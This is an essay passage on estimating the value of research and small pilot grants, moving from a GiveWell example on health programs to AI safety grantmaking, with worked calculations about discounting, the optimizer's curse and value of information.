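In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, GiveWell's Dan Brown gives an example of valuing research on health programs. Brown supposes that a $2 million study has a 30% chance of leading GiveWell to move $10 million a year for ten years into a program 11 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households, instead of one 10 times as cost-effective. The expected gain is 0.3 × $100 million × (11 − 10), equivalent to giving those households $30 million. Spending the $2 million directly on the existing program would be equivalent to giving them $20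 million, so the study looks 50% better, before allowing for delay.

This advantage could easily disappear. If the results took five years to arrive and GiveWell discounted later benefits by 4% a year, the two options would be about equal. The optimizer's curse can also eliminate the advantage, because GiveWell would move the money only after a good result. If the new program were really 10.67 times as good as cash instead of 11, a 3% overstatement, the study would not have been worth paying for. The calculation therefore holds only if the estimate of 11 has already been corrected for the optimizer's curse.

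AI safety funders can rarely count on a lesson staying useful for ten years. In a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), the grantmaker Claire Zabel pointed out that research areas such as mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside neural networks) can go in and out of fashion within a few years. An organization that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value after an election. If the lesson in Brown's example lasted two years instead of ten, the gain would fall from $30 million to $6 million, below the $20 million cost.

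Follow-up funding can be far larger than the first grant. Manifund, a platform that lets individual experts give out other people's money, describes an example in *Regranting in 2026*. In August 2023, four of these experts gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. It later merged into an organization called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant that funder had made. Manifund argues that giving depends on rare successes, so a few of them can prove the value of its program.

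Like the MATS grant, though, this one became an example because it succeeded. The relevant figure is the return on all the grants made since 2023, including those that produced nothing. The $160 million also went to a larger organization, whose founders included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Someone else might have given Timaeus its start, and Coefficient Giving might have funded similar work without it. The value of the first grant is how much it improved the way the later money was spent.

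The information a small grant can reveal about a project matters more than how uncertain the project is. Suppose a funder is considering a $50,000 pilot of proposal F before deciding where to put a further $1 million, and the alternative is C, worth 1.9 times the bar. With the narrow prior, F is worth 1.3 times the bar, so spending the $50,000 on F instead of C loses about $31,000 of value at the bar. If the pilot revealed F's true value exactly, the funder could switch to F whenever it turned out better than C. Being able to switch would be worth about $380,000 at the bar, twelve times the cost.

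But a real pilot, like the first phase of the $500,000 grant, would mostly check the team's chance of success. If errors in estimating that chance contribute 0.48 orders of magnitude of noise to F's total of 1.2, removing them would only lower the total to 1.1. F would then almost never overtake C, and the information would be worth about $1,400, less than a twentieth of the pilot's cost.

Small grants look better when the projects differ mainly in who is doing the work and share the larger unknown, which is how much success would reduce the risk of catastrophe. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a round of this type, in which a new database of AI safety projects will distribute $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Suppose a funder gives $50,000 each to 20 unknown teams drawn at random from the narrow prior. The funder then estimates each team's value from its work, with noise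 of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and gives more money to the team with the highest estimate if its corrected value is higher than C's.

The teams are worth 0.61 times the bar on average, so spending $1 million on the first round instead of on C loses value equal to $1.3 million granted at the bar. Each follow-up dollar gains an average of $0.53 in the same units over giving it to C, including cases where no team beats C and the money goes to C. The first round is therefore worthwhile if the follow-up is at least $2.5 million. That is a lot for a small donor, but modest if large funders act on the results.

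The funder could improve these odds by reading the applications before the first round instead of choosing teams at random. It also has to apply the correction in the second round, because the winner's uncorrected results would typically overstate its value by a factor of about 4.6.
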